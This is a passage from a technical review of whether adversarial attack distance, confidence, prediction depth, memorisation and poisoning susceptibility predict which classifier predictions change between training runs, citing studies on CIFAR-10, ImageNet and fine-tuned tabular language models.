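The third score, ensemble agreement, averages the differences in predicted probabilities between every pair of networks in a collection. On the three smaller datasets, the networks differed in their random starting weights, although the general description of the score also includes varying network size and the subset of data used. On ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues used 11 ready-made networks of different designs, so the score there reflects differences between architectures as well as between runs. The remaining two scores were the collection's average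 confidence and the amount of noise that can be added in privacy-preserving training before networks stop classifying an example correctly.

All five scores correlated with one another on all four datasets. Ensemble agreement and confidence correlated most strongly, as expected, since both are computed from the same networks. Attack distance correlated "very strongly" with holdout retraining on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, which Carlini and colleagues had not expected. On ImageNet, attack distance instead correlated most strongly with ensemble agreement and confidence.

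They explain the link by each image's distance from the decision boundary, since an attack moves the image and fine-tuning moves the boundary. They suggest that confidence is a good guide to this distance on ImageNet because the task is hard enough. Confidence could hardly be a good guide on MNIST, where the networks gave most images, even mislabelled ones, a probability of 0.999 or more. They also propose holdout retraining as a substitute for attack distance in tasks such as text generation, where it is unclear what counts as a successful attack.

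Some correlation would be likely even without a boundary effect, because almost any two measures of how hard an image is will agree to some extent. In *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024) compared the published holdout-retraining and ensemble-agreement scores for CIFAR-10 with eight other difficulty scores, averaged over 40 runs of a small network. These included the average error during training and how often the network learned an image and then forgot it. Every pair had a rank correlation above 0.6, and a single common factor accounted for about 85% of the variation. They conclude that a correlation must be quite high to show that two scores share more than a link to general difficulty. They did not include adversarial attacks in the comparison. Carlini and colleagues single out attack distance and holdout retraining, which suggests that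 these two measures were more strongly correlated than difficulty measures generally are on the smaller datasets, but not on ImageNet.

Differences between classes may also contribute to the correlation. In CIFAR-10, cats and dogs were common among the images whose predictions moved most in holdout retraining, and automobiles and frogs were common among those that moved least. In Fashion-MNIST, shirts were common among the images that moved most and trousers among those that moved least. If classes like cats are also easier to attack than classes like automobiles, the two scores will correlate over the whole dataset even if they are unrelated within each class. Computing correlations within each class would remove this effect.

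### Why fine-tuning is a weaker test than a fresh run

The second network in holdout retraining starts from the weights of the first. Carlini and colleagues stress that this was necessary because, when they trained the second network from scratch, the randomness of training made the rankings unstable and the results "specious". But that same randomness causes churn between runs. Their correlation is therefore evidence about how predictions drift when one network trains on new data, and only indirect evidence about whether two independent runs will agree.

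Fine-tuning the same network that was attacked may also make the correlation look stronger than it would be for fresh runs. Suppose an image has a large average score gap but happens to land near the boundary in one network. An attack on that network finds a short distance, and fine-tuning it easily changes the prediction, even though most fresh runs would put the image well within its usual side. Chance variation in that one network then affects both scores in the same direction.

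The rankings are unstable because a single pair of runs reveals little about a single image, not because fresh runs have no pattern. If two fresh runs disagree about an image 40% of the time, the image will look stable in 60% of pairs. Training more networks fixes this. Jiang, Talwar and colleagues (2020) did so for CIFAR-10 in *Characterizing Structural Regularities of Labeled Data in Overparameterized Models*, training 2,000 networks from scratch at each of several training-set sizes, each on a random subset of the data. For each image, they recorded the share of networks not trained on it that classified it correctly. They then sorted the images into 30 groups by their average score, and the groups stayed in the same order whether the networks trained on 10% of the data or 90%.

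This consistency score measures correctness, so it cannot simply replace holdout retraining in a correlation with attack distance. If a share $c$ of runs classify an image correctly, the probability that exactly one of two runs is right is $2c(1-c)$. That is 50% when $c$ is 0.5, but only 9.5% when $c$ is 0.95 or 0.05. An image that nearly every run gets wrong can therefore be as stable as one that nearly every run gets right. CIFAR-10 contains such images. As the training set grew, accuracy on the lowest-scoring groups fell below the 10% expected from random guessing. Jiang and colleagues suspect that these images resemble another class and that more training data therefore makes models more likely to misclassify them.

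Watson-Daniels and colleagues provide some evidence that different kinds of retraining change predictions on the same inputs. They compared inputs whose predicted class changed after a small update to the training data with inputs on which almost equally accurate models disagree. For one type of network, designed to estimate its own uncertainty, 81–91% of the first group also belonged to the second. This was the highest overlap among the model types they tried, and a large second group would contain many of the changed inputs by chance. Still, the overlap gives some reason to think that results from fine-tuning carry over to fresh training runs.

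### Prediction variance from most to least fragile

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness*, used independent runs. They attacked every test image with the $L_2$ attack, sorted the images by attack distance and split them into ten equal groups, from most to least fragile.

| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Test images per group |
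|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-29 | 91.4% | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet-28-10 | 79.2% | 1,000 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 77.7% | 2,500 |

The attack succeeded on every image, so every image has a distance. However, the search for the constant $c$, which balances success against distance, had only three steps, so some distances are probably too long. This would add noise to the ranking but is unlikely to create a trend.

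For each group they computed the prediction variance over $M$ runs, giving five as a typical number:

$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(\hat p_{m,i}-\bar p_i\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of images in the group, $\hat p_{m,i}$ is the probability that run $m$ gives for image $i$, and $\bar p_i$ is its average over the runs. On all three datasets, the fragile groups had much higher variance than the robust ones.

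The formula does not specify which class the probability refers to. If one run is 95% sure that an image shows a cat and another is 95% sure that it shows a dog, the probability of "cat" differs greatly between them, but each run's confidence in its own answer is the same. Another result in the paper suggests that the formula does not use this confidence. Ordinary networks had an average variance of 0.116 on deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, but if each run's confidence in its own answer lay between 0.5 and 1, the variance of that confidence over five runs could not exceed 0.075. So the variance probably does reflect disagreement about the class, at least when the runs are confident.

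Qin and colleagues also examined accuracy and calibration in the ten groups. Accuracy and confidence both rose with attack distance, and confidence was higher than accuracy in every group. The gap was widest among fragile images, so these generally had the largest calibration error, while the error among the most robust images was close to zero. ImageNet followed the general trend, except that its most fragile group was relatively well calibrated, which they tentatively attribute to the larger training set and less overfitting. The variance in that group was still high, so an image's predicted probabilities can differ considerably between training runs even when its group's confidence is about right on average.

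These results led to a training method that softens the labels of easily attacked examples. Whether the correlation justifies singling out those examples depends on the data used to compute the ten averages.

### From group averages to single images

Averaging over large groups can make a weak relation look strong. For example, if fragility and instability both follow bell curves and have a correlation of 0.3 across individual images, each accounts for only 9% of the variation in the other. If 10,000 such images are sorted by fragility and split into ten equal groups, the average instability of the groups will rise from about half a standard deviation below the mean to half a standard deviation above it, with a standard error of 0.03 standard deviations for each group. The correlation between the groups' average fragility and average instability will be above 0.99, even though many fragile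 images can be stable and many robust ones unstable.

Grouping was nevertheless a sensible choice with so few runs. When values follow a bell curve, a variance estimated from five of them has a typical error of about 71% of its true size. A ranking of single images by such estimates would mostly reflect noise, but averaging over 1,000 images removes most of it. Even scores that are less noisy than a variance need many runs. Kwok and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by difficulty, averaging each score over five runs, then repeated the ranking with five other runs. Depending on the score, the typical image moved by 3–10% of the list's length, and some moved as much as 40%. For most scores, the harder images also varied more between runs, which fits the pattern in the ten groups.

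Attack distances also vary between training runs. Paiton and colleagues measured this variation in MNIST networks trained with five seeds. The distance for a given image varied less across seeds than distances varied across images within one seed, so attack distance is partly a property of the image. But this comparison covers images at all distances, not just the ones near the boundary that cause most churn.

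Noise of this kind normally weakens a correlation, but it can also create a correlation if the attacked network is among the runs used to compute the variance. If an image is usually far from the boundary but falls close to it in the attacked run, that run gives the image a short attack distance and also raises its variance. Attacking one set of networks and measuring change across a separate set would prevent this.

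High variance also does not necessarily mean that the predicted class changes, as Miller and Blume found for patients far from the treatment threshold. The average variance of a fragile group does not show how much comes from images that change class and how much from images that keep their class but vary in confidence.

There is an indirect argument that churn must be low in the most robust groups. Two runs can only disagree about an image if at least one of them is wrong, so churn in a group is at most the sum of the two runs' error rates. If both runs get 99% of the most robust tenth right, they can disagree on at most 2% of it. This limit is looser for the fragile groups because accuracy is lower there. Since accuracy rose with attack distance in all three datasets, churn probably fell as attack distance increased. But this argument uses only accuracy, so it would work equally well for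 any score that separates easy images from hard ones, and it does not show that being near the boundary matters in itself.

### Confidence as a rival explanation

Fragile images also get less confident predictions, and less confident probabilities have more room to vary. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so its square is never larger than the probability itself. If its average over the runs is $\bar p$, then

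$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\hat p_m-\bar p)^2 \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \hat p_m^2-\bar p^2 \;\le\; \bar p-\bar p^2 \;=\; \bar p(1-\bar p)$$

Qin and colleagues divide by $M-1$ instead of $M$, which raises this ceiling by a factor of 5/4 for five runs. The variance reaches the ceiling only if every run gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. For an image with an average probability of 0.99, the ceiling is about 0.01, so its variance must be low however much its scores change between runs.

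Ordinary variation stays well below the ceiling, but confidence affects this variation even more than it affects the ceiling itself, because softmax multiplies small score noise by about $p(1-p)$. The last column below applies this factor, for two classes, to images whose score gap has a standard deviation of 0.5 between runs at every level of confidence.

| Average probability | Highest possible variance | Highest possible with five runs, dividing by four | Variance from equal score noise |
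|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.012 | 0.00002 |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.002 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.009 |
| 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.014 |

Retraining changes the scores by the same amount in every row, yet the variance at 0.60 is almost 600 times as large as at 0.99. This effect alone could make variance fall steeply from the most fragile group to the most robust, even if retraining changed the scores of fragile and robust images equally.

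Holdout retraining has the same problem. With two classes, the divergence $D$ equals the change in probability multiplied by the change in the score gap. If fine-tuning raises the gap from 0 to 1, the probability goes from 0.5 to 0.73 and the divergence is 0.23. If it raises the gap from 5 to 6, the probability goes from 0.993 to 0.998 and the divergence is 0.004. The gap grows by 1 in both cases, but the first image looks about 55 times as unstable as the second.

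The correlation between attack distance and instability may be real and still be explained by confidence, because a small score gap may make an image both easy to attack and likely to change class. In the flip formula, a steeper slope makes an image easier to attack but no less stable. The formula therefore predicts that once the average gap is known, attack distance adds no information about stability, unless retraining disturbs the scores more where the slope is steep. If that prediction is right, running an attack to find unstable images wastes computing time, because the network's own scores already identify them.

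A test would check whether, among images with similar confidence, such as an average probability between 0.85 and 0.90, the more easily attacked ones change class more often under retraining. The average should come from many runs, because the confidence from one run is a noisy estimate of it. With a single run, attack distance might appear to add information merely because it is a second measurement of the same gap. Neither Carlini and colleagues nor Qin and colleagues report such a comparison, and none seems to have been published since.

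The limited evidence suggests that confidence and attack distance are not interchangeable. For instance, MNIST networks classify handwritten 1s with high confidence, although a small perturbation changes the answer. Confidence also predicts churn inconsistently. Watson-Daniels and colleagues found that in their uncertainty-aware networks, a model's uncertainty was a good indicator of which predictions changed after small data updates, but in ordinary networks the strength of the relation varied by dataset. Another measure might therefore predict churn better, but their results don't indicate that attack distance would.

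On training images, attack distance has a practical advantage over confidence. Qin and colleagues note that a network can fit its training set so closely that its confidence is near 100% on every image, which makes confidence useless for ranking them. Attack distances still differ between these images, so they can be used instead. The logit margin takes less compute and can also rank the images, because margins of 8 and 15 are easy to tell apart even though both give a probability above 0.999.

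### Fine-tuned language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the ten-group measurement on vision transformers, or to have compared attack distance with change between runs in a language model. The closest experiment uses random sampling instead of an attack. In *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned pre-trained language models to classify table rows written out as sentences, such as descriptions of loan applicants or heart patients. They fine-tuned 40 models with different random seeds on each of six datasets. In most settings, pairs of models with similar accuracy disagreed on 5% to 11% of inputs.

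They wanted to predict which inputs these would be from one model alone. Their score, called local stability, starts from the numerical form in which the model receives the sentence, its embedding. It takes $k$ random points $x_i$ close to the input $x$ and combines the model's probabilities $f$ for the predicted class:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} f(x_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left|f(x)-f(x_i)\right|$$

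The first term is the average confidence in the neighbourhood, and the second is a penalty for how much the neighbours' confidence differs from the input's. If the model gives the input a probability of 0.9 and all the neighbours get about the same, the score is about 0.9. If the neighbours all get 0.6 instead, the score is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3.

The table gives the strength of the rank correlation between each predictor and the instability measured over the 40 models. Hamman and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 128 labelled examples.

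| Dataset | Disagreement: confidence | Disagreement: local stability | Variance: confidence | Variance: local stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.84 |
| German Credit | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Diabetes | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Bank | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Heart | 0.46 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Car | 0.26 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.93 |

On four of the six datasets, the model's behaviour around an input predicted both class changes and variance under retraining much better than its confidence at the input itself. On German Credit and Diabetes, using the neighbourhood made little difference. These results are the best available evidence that a model's behaviour around an input carries information about retraining that its confidence at that input does not.

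Hamman and colleagues' result does not hold confidence fixed, because confidence is part of their score. They plotted the boundaries of models fine-tuned on simple two-dimensional data and found small patches of the wrong class, even where the model should have been sure. The patches were in different places after each run. In such a model, the confidence at a single point may depend on whether the point falls in a patch. Averaging over 30 neighbours smooths the patches out and may simply give a better estimate of the average confidence over many runs. That would explain the high correlations without any role for distance to the boundary. It would also fit their finding that the variability of the neighbours, used without the average, was consistently a worse predictor than the full score.

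The score worked best with a sampling radius of 0.01. At 0.0001, the neighbours were nearly identical to the input, and the score predicted no better than plain confidence. At 0.1, it retained no information about the input. An attack needs no sampling radius because it searches outward until the class changes. In a speckled model, however, it might stop at the nearest patch of another class, which might not exist after retraining. Attack distance may therefore predict retraining changes less well in these models than in image classifiers with smoother boundaries.

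On the Adult dataset, Hamman and colleagues also tried a method that searches adversarially over the model's weights instead of the input. It looks for small weight changes that alter predictions while keeping the model accurate. Its correlation with disagreement, this time over 100 models, was 0.71, compared with 0.61 for confidence and 0.96 for local stability. It took 977.6 minutes to evaluate the test set, while local stability took 19.4.

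Hamman and colleagues also support their score with a theorem. Under assumptions about how the fine-tuned models vary, and for any tolerance $\epsilon$ above a certain minimum, the average model's probability is at least $S(x)-\epsilon$ with probability at least $1-\exp(-k\epsilon^2/32)$. With $k=30$, the number of neighbours they used, and a tolerance of 0.2, the theorem guarantees this bound with a probability of only about 4%. Raising that to 95% would take about 2,400 neighbours, so the case for local stability depends on the measured correlations.

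In a larger test on about 100,000 hospital records, 20% of predictions had a confidence of at least 0.75 but a local stability below 0.75. Hamman and colleagues call these predictions "confident but unstable" based only on their scores. They trained just one model on those records, because training 40 would have taken more than five days, so they did not observe whether the predictions changed under retraining.

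## Properties that fragile and unstable inputs share

In the flip formula, an input is both easy to attack and likely to change class because it is close to the boundary. Another explanation is that some inputs are hard or unusual, because they are blurred, rare or mislabelled, and that this makes them fragile and, separately, unstable. Attack distance and instability would then correlate even if distance had no effect on instability. In that case, moving the boundary away from a hard input might protect it from attack without making its prediction more stable.

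### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measured an input's difficulty by how late in the network its prediction settles. They passed every training image through a trained network and recorded its embedding, the list of numbers the network computes for it, after each layer. For any image, they then found the 30 training images with the nearest embeddings at each layer and took the most common label among them. The image's prediction depth is the earliest layer at which this label matches the network's final answer and continues to match it in all later layers.

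Suppose a network classifies an image as a ship, and the votes from the raw input onwards are plane, ship, plane, ship, ship, ship. Counting the raw input as layer 0, the prediction depth is 3, because every vote from layer 3 onwards is "ship". Typical members of a class tend to have low depths, while confusing or mislabelled images have high ones. The depths were similar across random seeds and, to a lesser extent, across types of network.

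Images with greater depth tend to have smaller input and logit margins. Baldock and colleagues trained 25 VGG16 networks on CIFAR-10 with different seeds and averaged each test image's depth and margins over the runs. Mean depth correlated at −0.69 with the logarithm of the input margin and −0.70 with the logarithm of the logit margin. They estimated input margins with the gradient formula and did not run an attack, so the −0.69 correlation may not hold for attack distances.

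Depth is also related to stability. Across 250 runs that differed in seed and in which 10% of the data they left out, depth set a linear lower bound on consensus-consistency, the share of runs that agree with the most common prediction. Images with low depth were all consistent, but those with high depth varied. In another test, Baldock and colleagues measured depth in one network and agreement among 24 others that differed from it only in seed. Average agreement still fell as depth rose.

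Margins varied most among images with low depth, which had stable predictions. At high depth, nearly all margins were small, but consistency varied. So images with small margins can differ considerably in stability.

### What two correlations with depth imply

It is tempting to conclude that fragile images must be unstable because depth goes with both properties. But two quantities can each correlate with a third without correlating strongly with each other. If depth has correlation $r_1$ with the log input margin and $r_2$ with instability, the correlation between margin and instability can lie anywhere between

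$$r_1 r_2 - \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)} \quad\text{and}\quad r_1 r_2 + \sqrt{(1-r_1^2)(1-r_2^2)}$$

Baldock and colleagues give a bound on consistency, not a correlation, so $r_2$ has to be assumed. The table uses their value of −0.69 for $r_1$.

| Assumed correlation of depth with instability | Possible correlation of input margin with instability | Value if depth is the only link |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.97 to +0.28 | −0.35 |
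| 0.7 | −1.00 to +0.03 | −0.48 |
| 0.9 | −0.94 to −0.31 | −0.62 |

With an assumed correlation of 0.7, the relation between margin and instability could be anything from perfect to nonexistent. The last column is the product $r_1r_2$, the correlation one would find if margin and instability shared only what depth captures. A stronger correlation would suggest some further link, perhaps a geometric one. The actual correlation could be calculated from the same 25 runs, but Baldock and colleagues do not report it.

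Even that figure would need careful interpretation, because depth is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Suppose difficulty is the only link between margin and instability, but depth has a correlation of 0.85 with true difficulty. With an $r_2$ of 0.7, margin and instability would then have a correlation of −0.67 instead of −0.48, and the difference could easily be mistaken for a direct effect of distance.

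Baldock and colleagues also changed the logit margins deliberately. Standard training rewards a network for raising its margins even on images it already classifies correctly, so they switched to a loss that doesn't, and took very small steps, each computed on the whole training set. On a two-class task (horses against deer), the mean logit margin fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the network separated the classes only in its last layers, which implies high prediction depths.

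This is weak evidence that margins control depth. Accuracy also fell, from 87.6% to 69.5%, and changing the loss alone cut the mean margin to 0.06 without the same delay. A small logit margin also doesn't necessarily mean the boundary is nearby, since dividing every score by a thousand shrinks every logit margin without moving any boundary. Baldock and colleagues note that many unknown factors may have contributed.

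### Hard images with stable predictions

An image's prediction depth can be quite different in networks that trained on it and networks that did not. Baldock and colleagues used the two depths to separate four kinds of difficulty, shown here with their examples from the CIFAR-10 class "bird".

| Kind | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Example | Predictions when held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
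| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds | Right and consistent |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds in flight against a blue sky | Nearly always wrong, but consistent |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches | Often wrong and less consistent |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs, rare kinds of bird | Can depend strongly on the seed |

A bird against a blue sky is hard because networks misclassify it, but they consistently classify it as an aeroplane, so retraining rarely changes the answer. If the general relation between depth and margin holds for such images, they should also be fairly difficult to attack. An unclear photograph is hard because the network has no settled answer for it, and only this kind of difficulty could make an image both fragile and unstable.

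The ostriches show that a prediction can go wrong late in the network. For the 100 images that best fitted this description, the vote among nearest neighbours at the fourth layer was right 98% of the time, while the full network was right 25% of the time. This suggests that the early layers had sorted these images correctly and the later ones changed the result. Finding these images required their labels, so the method can't be used as it stands to correct predictions.

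Variants of a network seem to misclassify many hard ImageNet images consistently. *Trivial or impossible* (Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues, 2021) compared 13 variants of one network that differed in properties such as seed, data order, optimiser and architecture. All 13 classified 48.2% of the test images correctly and all 13 misclassified 14.3%. On the remaining 37.5%, some were right and others wrong. If every image had been equally hard and the networks' errors independent, all 13 would have been right on less than 1% of images. The average network misclassified 31% of images, so nearly half of its errors were on images that every variant got wrong.

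Meding and colleagues recorded whether each network classified an image correctly, but not which class it chose. The networks may therefore have given different wrong answers to some of the images they all got wrong, and those images would count towards churn. Still, when the researchers removed the images that all networks got right or all got wrong, agreement between many pairs of networks fell close to the level expected by chance. The images that only some networks got right account for most of the difference between models.

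A single scale of difficulty therefore can't explain instability well, because it places the consistently wrong images at one end and the unstable ones nearer the middle. Kwok and colleagues found that a single factor explained most of the variation in difficulty scores, but they derived it from training images only. They suggest that a second dimension appears for test images, which would fit Baldock and colleagues' use of two depths. Even among training images, the ensemble agreement and holdout retraining scores each varied partly independently of the other scores.

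### Memorised and mislabelled examples

A network can learn a label that nothing else in the data supports. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, call this memorisation and define an example's score as the difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{mem}(x) = \Pr[\text{correct} \mid x \text{ in the training set}] - \Pr[\text{correct} \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

"What Neural Networks Memorize and Why" scores each training example by how much more often networks classify it correctly when they have trained on it. Leaving out one example at a time would take millions of runs, so the paper trains thousands of networks on random 70% subsets and compares the runs that included each example with those that did not. On ImageNet, about 32% of training examples scored 0.3 or more, and these included both mislabelled and atypical images. They were still useful for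 training, because removing them lowered test accuracy by 3.4 points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6.

A memorised example is by definition unstable when the training sample changes, but it can be stable when only the seed changes. For example, suppose a mislabelled image is given its wrong label by every run that trains on it, but by only 5% of runs that don't. Its memorisation score is the difference between those rates, 0.95. Runs on the full dataset always agree about the image, but two runs on separate random 70% subsets disagree 41% of the time, mostly because only one of them included it.

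A network's training error also tends to curve more sharply around memorised examples. *Memorization Through the Lens of Curvature of Loss Function Around Samples* (Garg, Ravikumar and Roy, 2023) measured how sharply the slope of the error changes as one moves away from an image. These curvature scores had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with Feldman and Zhang's memorisation scores on CIFAR-100 and 0.72 on ImageNet. This is weaker evidence than correlations of the same size would be, because two unrelated lists of numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1 have a cosine similarity of about 0.75 (for more lopsided lists, it is lower).

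Their test with deliberate labelling errors is stronger evidence. They gave 1% of CIFAR-10 training images a wrong label, and a mislabelled image had higher curvature than a correctly labelled one 97.4% of the time. When they trained without the usual penalty on large weights, 45 of the 100 ImageNet images with the highest curvature had a duplicate with a different label. If the two copies differ by only a few pixel values, a network that fits both labels must place a decision boundary between them, so both have a tiny input margin.

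Mislabelled examples can also make the inputs around them fragile. The proof in *How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) relies on the fact that if a network fits one mislabelled point in a region that otherwise belongs to a single class, an attacker can change the prediction for any input in that region by moving it to that point. With plenty of data, even rare label errors can have this effect. If 1% of labels are wrong and a region contains 500 training examples, the chance that all 500 are labelled correctly is below 1%.

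Sanyal and colleagues checked this on a task built from two handwritten digits with random noise added to the pixels. Most successful attacks ended up close to mislabelled training examples in the network's internal representation. In another artificial task, ordinary training fitted even small, isolated groups of correctly labelled points, but left very small margins around many groups. Rare examples can therefore be fragile even when all the labels are correct. *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise* (2022) extends the theoretical result to every input distribution with bounded support, if the sample is large enough.

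A memorised point can therefore make nearby inputs both fragile and unstable. It creates a pocket of another class, which brings the decision boundary close to those inputs. If the point is missing from the next training sample, the pocket disappears and predictions near it may change. Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that this happens, though not often. They found 1,462 ImageNet test images, or 2.92% of the test set, for which including a single memorised training example raised the chance of a correct answer by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 of them, only one training example had an effect that large. The full share may be higher, because the cut-off excludes weaker effects.

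The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) infers instead that memorisation is not the source of adversarial vulnerability. It follows earlier work that attributes the vulnerability to non-robust features, which are patterns that help a network predict labels but that an attacker can easily alter. This doesn't rule out a role for memorisation here, because non-robust features could explain why nearly all inputs to ordinary networks are easy to attack, and memorised points could explain why some are easier to attack than others. Sanyal and colleagues also say that networks are far more vulnerable than memorised errors alone would make them.

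### Which predictions data poisoning can change

In targeted data poisoning, an attacker alters some of the training images so that a network trained on them assigns an unaltered test image to a class of the attacker's choosing. A successful attack shows that the prediction is unstable under a small, deliberately chosen change to the training data. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Samples Are Equal*, studied which test images are easiest to target. In most of their experiments, the attacker could make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images but could not change their labels.

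Their main predictor uses only clean training. Ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA) is the share of correct predictions for an image over all passes through the data and all random initialisations:

$$\text{EPA}(x) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f_{m,n}(x)=y\right]$$

Here $f_{m,n}$ is the network from initialisation $m$ after $n$ passes, and $y$ is the correct class. The CIFAR-10 experiment used 100 initialisations and 40 passes, giving 4,000 predictions per image.

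Images with low EPA were much easier to target. Attacks succeeded 22% of the time on a car image with an EPA of 0.999, and 90% of the time on one with an EPA of 0.68. Some low-EPA images were misclassified before any attack, so in one experiment Xu and colleagues kept only images that every clean run classified correctly at the end of training. They retrained just the last layer of a pre-trained network. One attack succeeded on 28.4% of the low-EPA images and 1.2% of the high-EPA images, and a stronger attack succeeded on 94.7% and 49.8%, respectively.

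Final confidence did not reveal this difference. In a test of attacks meant to make a network classify planes as birds, images with high EPA had an average confidence of 0.9985, and attacks on them succeeded 46.8% of the time. A second group had lower EPA but a confidence of 0.9999, and attacks on it succeeded 90.5% of the time. Given its higher confidence, the second group probably had larger logit margins too. The test covers only one pair of classes, and Xu and colleagues chose the second group partly for its high confidence, but the group with higher final confidence was clearly easier to attack.

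Xu and colleagues also write that distance to the decision boundary "falls short for neural networks" as a predictor, but they report no experiment comparing attack distance with poisoning success, so this remains a conjecture. They do test a kind of margin in weight space, the smallest step along the gradient that makes a clean network assign the image to the attacker's class. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, they compared the target that attackers reached least often with the one reached most often. The harder target required the larger step in eight classes, although the differences were small compared with the spread between images.

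They propose using EPA to flag predictions that may be unstable during routine model updates. But EPA, like the consistency score, measures correctness, so it would also flag images that networks consistently get wrong. Replacing the correct class in the formula with the most common prediction would fix this and remove the need for labels.

### Separating a common cause from the geometric link

In the flip formula, difficulty could make a prediction unstable by reducing the distance to the boundary, $d$, or by increasing the boundary displacement, $t$. If distance matters, the more fragile inputs should flip more often among equally hard inputs with similar displacement. If difficulty acts only through displacement, fragile and robust inputs of equal difficulty should flip equally often.

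Such a comparison needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the decision boundary. Depth, EPA and memorisation scores all come from trained networks, so holding them fixed may also hold much of the distance to the boundary fixed. *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines a hard example in its theoretical model as one closer to the boundary than an easy one, and under that definition the two explanations cannot be told apart.

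Artificial data allow an independent measure of difficulty, because the true boundary between the classes is known. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) describes networks trained to recognise whether a drawn curve crosses itself. The experimenters estimated each curve's distance to the true boundary in the space of numbers used to generate the drawings. They found that 6% of ordinary curves lay within a small fixed distance of it, compared with 53% of misclassified ones. Attacking many retrained networks on the same curves would show how fragile and unstable each curve is, which could then be compared with its distance to the boundary. For photographs, human judgement could provide the measure of difficulty. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one that every network got right and one that every network got wrong, and the participants picked out the easier image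 81% of the time.

A more direct test would change an image's distance from the boundary without changing its difficulty. One could take an easy image, find the shortest path to the average boundary of one set of networks, move the image part of the way along it, and count how often a separate set of networks changes its prediction. The image would look the same to a person and be no harder to classify. If it starts four displacements from the boundary and ends one away, then under the geometric account the share of runs that place it on the other side should rise from almost zero to 16%. If difficulty alone causes flips, the share should hardly change. However, the moved image is no longer a natural photograph, and the boundary may move more between runs in regions where networks have seen no data, so the test would also have to measure displacement at the new position.

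## Inputs that are fragile but stable, or robust but unstable

An attacker can change an ordinary image classifier's prediction on almost any image, but most images get the same prediction each time the network is retrained. Qin and colleagues' attack succeeded on every CIFAR-10 test image. If two training runs each matched their network's 91.4% accuracy, they would agree on at least 82.8% of those images, because at least one run is wrong wherever they disagree.

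Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, attacked a CIFAR-10 network with 94.1% accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 66.5% when the attack could change each colour value by up to 1/255 of its range, to 3.7% at 3/255 and to 0.7% at 5/255. If "fragile" meant that an invisible change can alter the prediction, nearly every image would be fragile, and fragility could not predict which few per cent flip under retraining. In the flip formula's terms, most images lie close to the boundary, but the boundary moves much less than that distance between runs.

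### Random changes and chosen changes

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks with random noise. They trained small networks to tell two CIFAR-10 classes apart, such as aeroplanes and cats, and an attack succeeded on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each successfully attacked image. With perturbations up to five times the length of the attack, at least one changed the prediction for only 2.6% of these images. At up to ten times the length, the figure was 40.6% for the small networks but only 2.5% for a standard ImageNet network.

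The difference comes from the number of dimensions. If the boundary near an image is flat, only movement straight towards it matters, and a random perturbation in $n$ dimensions typically has about $1/\sqrt n$ of its length in that direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so a random perturbation ten times as long as the shortest attack typically covers less than a fifth of the distance to the boundary. Sutton and colleagues prove that the chance of a random perturbation crossing a flat boundary shrinks exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

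If the boundaries were flat, 2,000 random perturbations ten times as long as the attack's should change the prediction for about one image in 30,000. The measured rate was 40.6%, so either the boundaries curve towards the images or the attacks overestimated the distance to the boundaries.

Sutton and colleagues also analysed a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as dimensions are added. Random noise then changes predictions at a constant rate. An input therefore needs some margin to withstand random changes, but that margin can be much too small to withstand an attack. Retraining is more like random noise than an attack, because it isn't designed to change the prediction for a particular image.

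### Shared boundaries and errors from limited data

This comparison can be made exactly in a linear model. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) assumes that the true class of an input $x$ depends on a score $w_\star\cdot x$, while the trained model uses slightly different weights $\hat w$. The paper calls an attack consistent if it changes the model's prediction but not the true score. An attack that also changes the true score may change the input's true class, in which case the model's new prediction may be correct.

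Let $\hat w_\perp$ be the part of the model's weights at right angles to the true weights. The shortest ordinary attack and the shortest consistent attack, measured in $L_2$ distance, have lengths

$$\frac{|\hat w\cdot x|}{\|\hat w\|} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{|\hat w\cdot x|}{\|\hat w_\perp\|}$$

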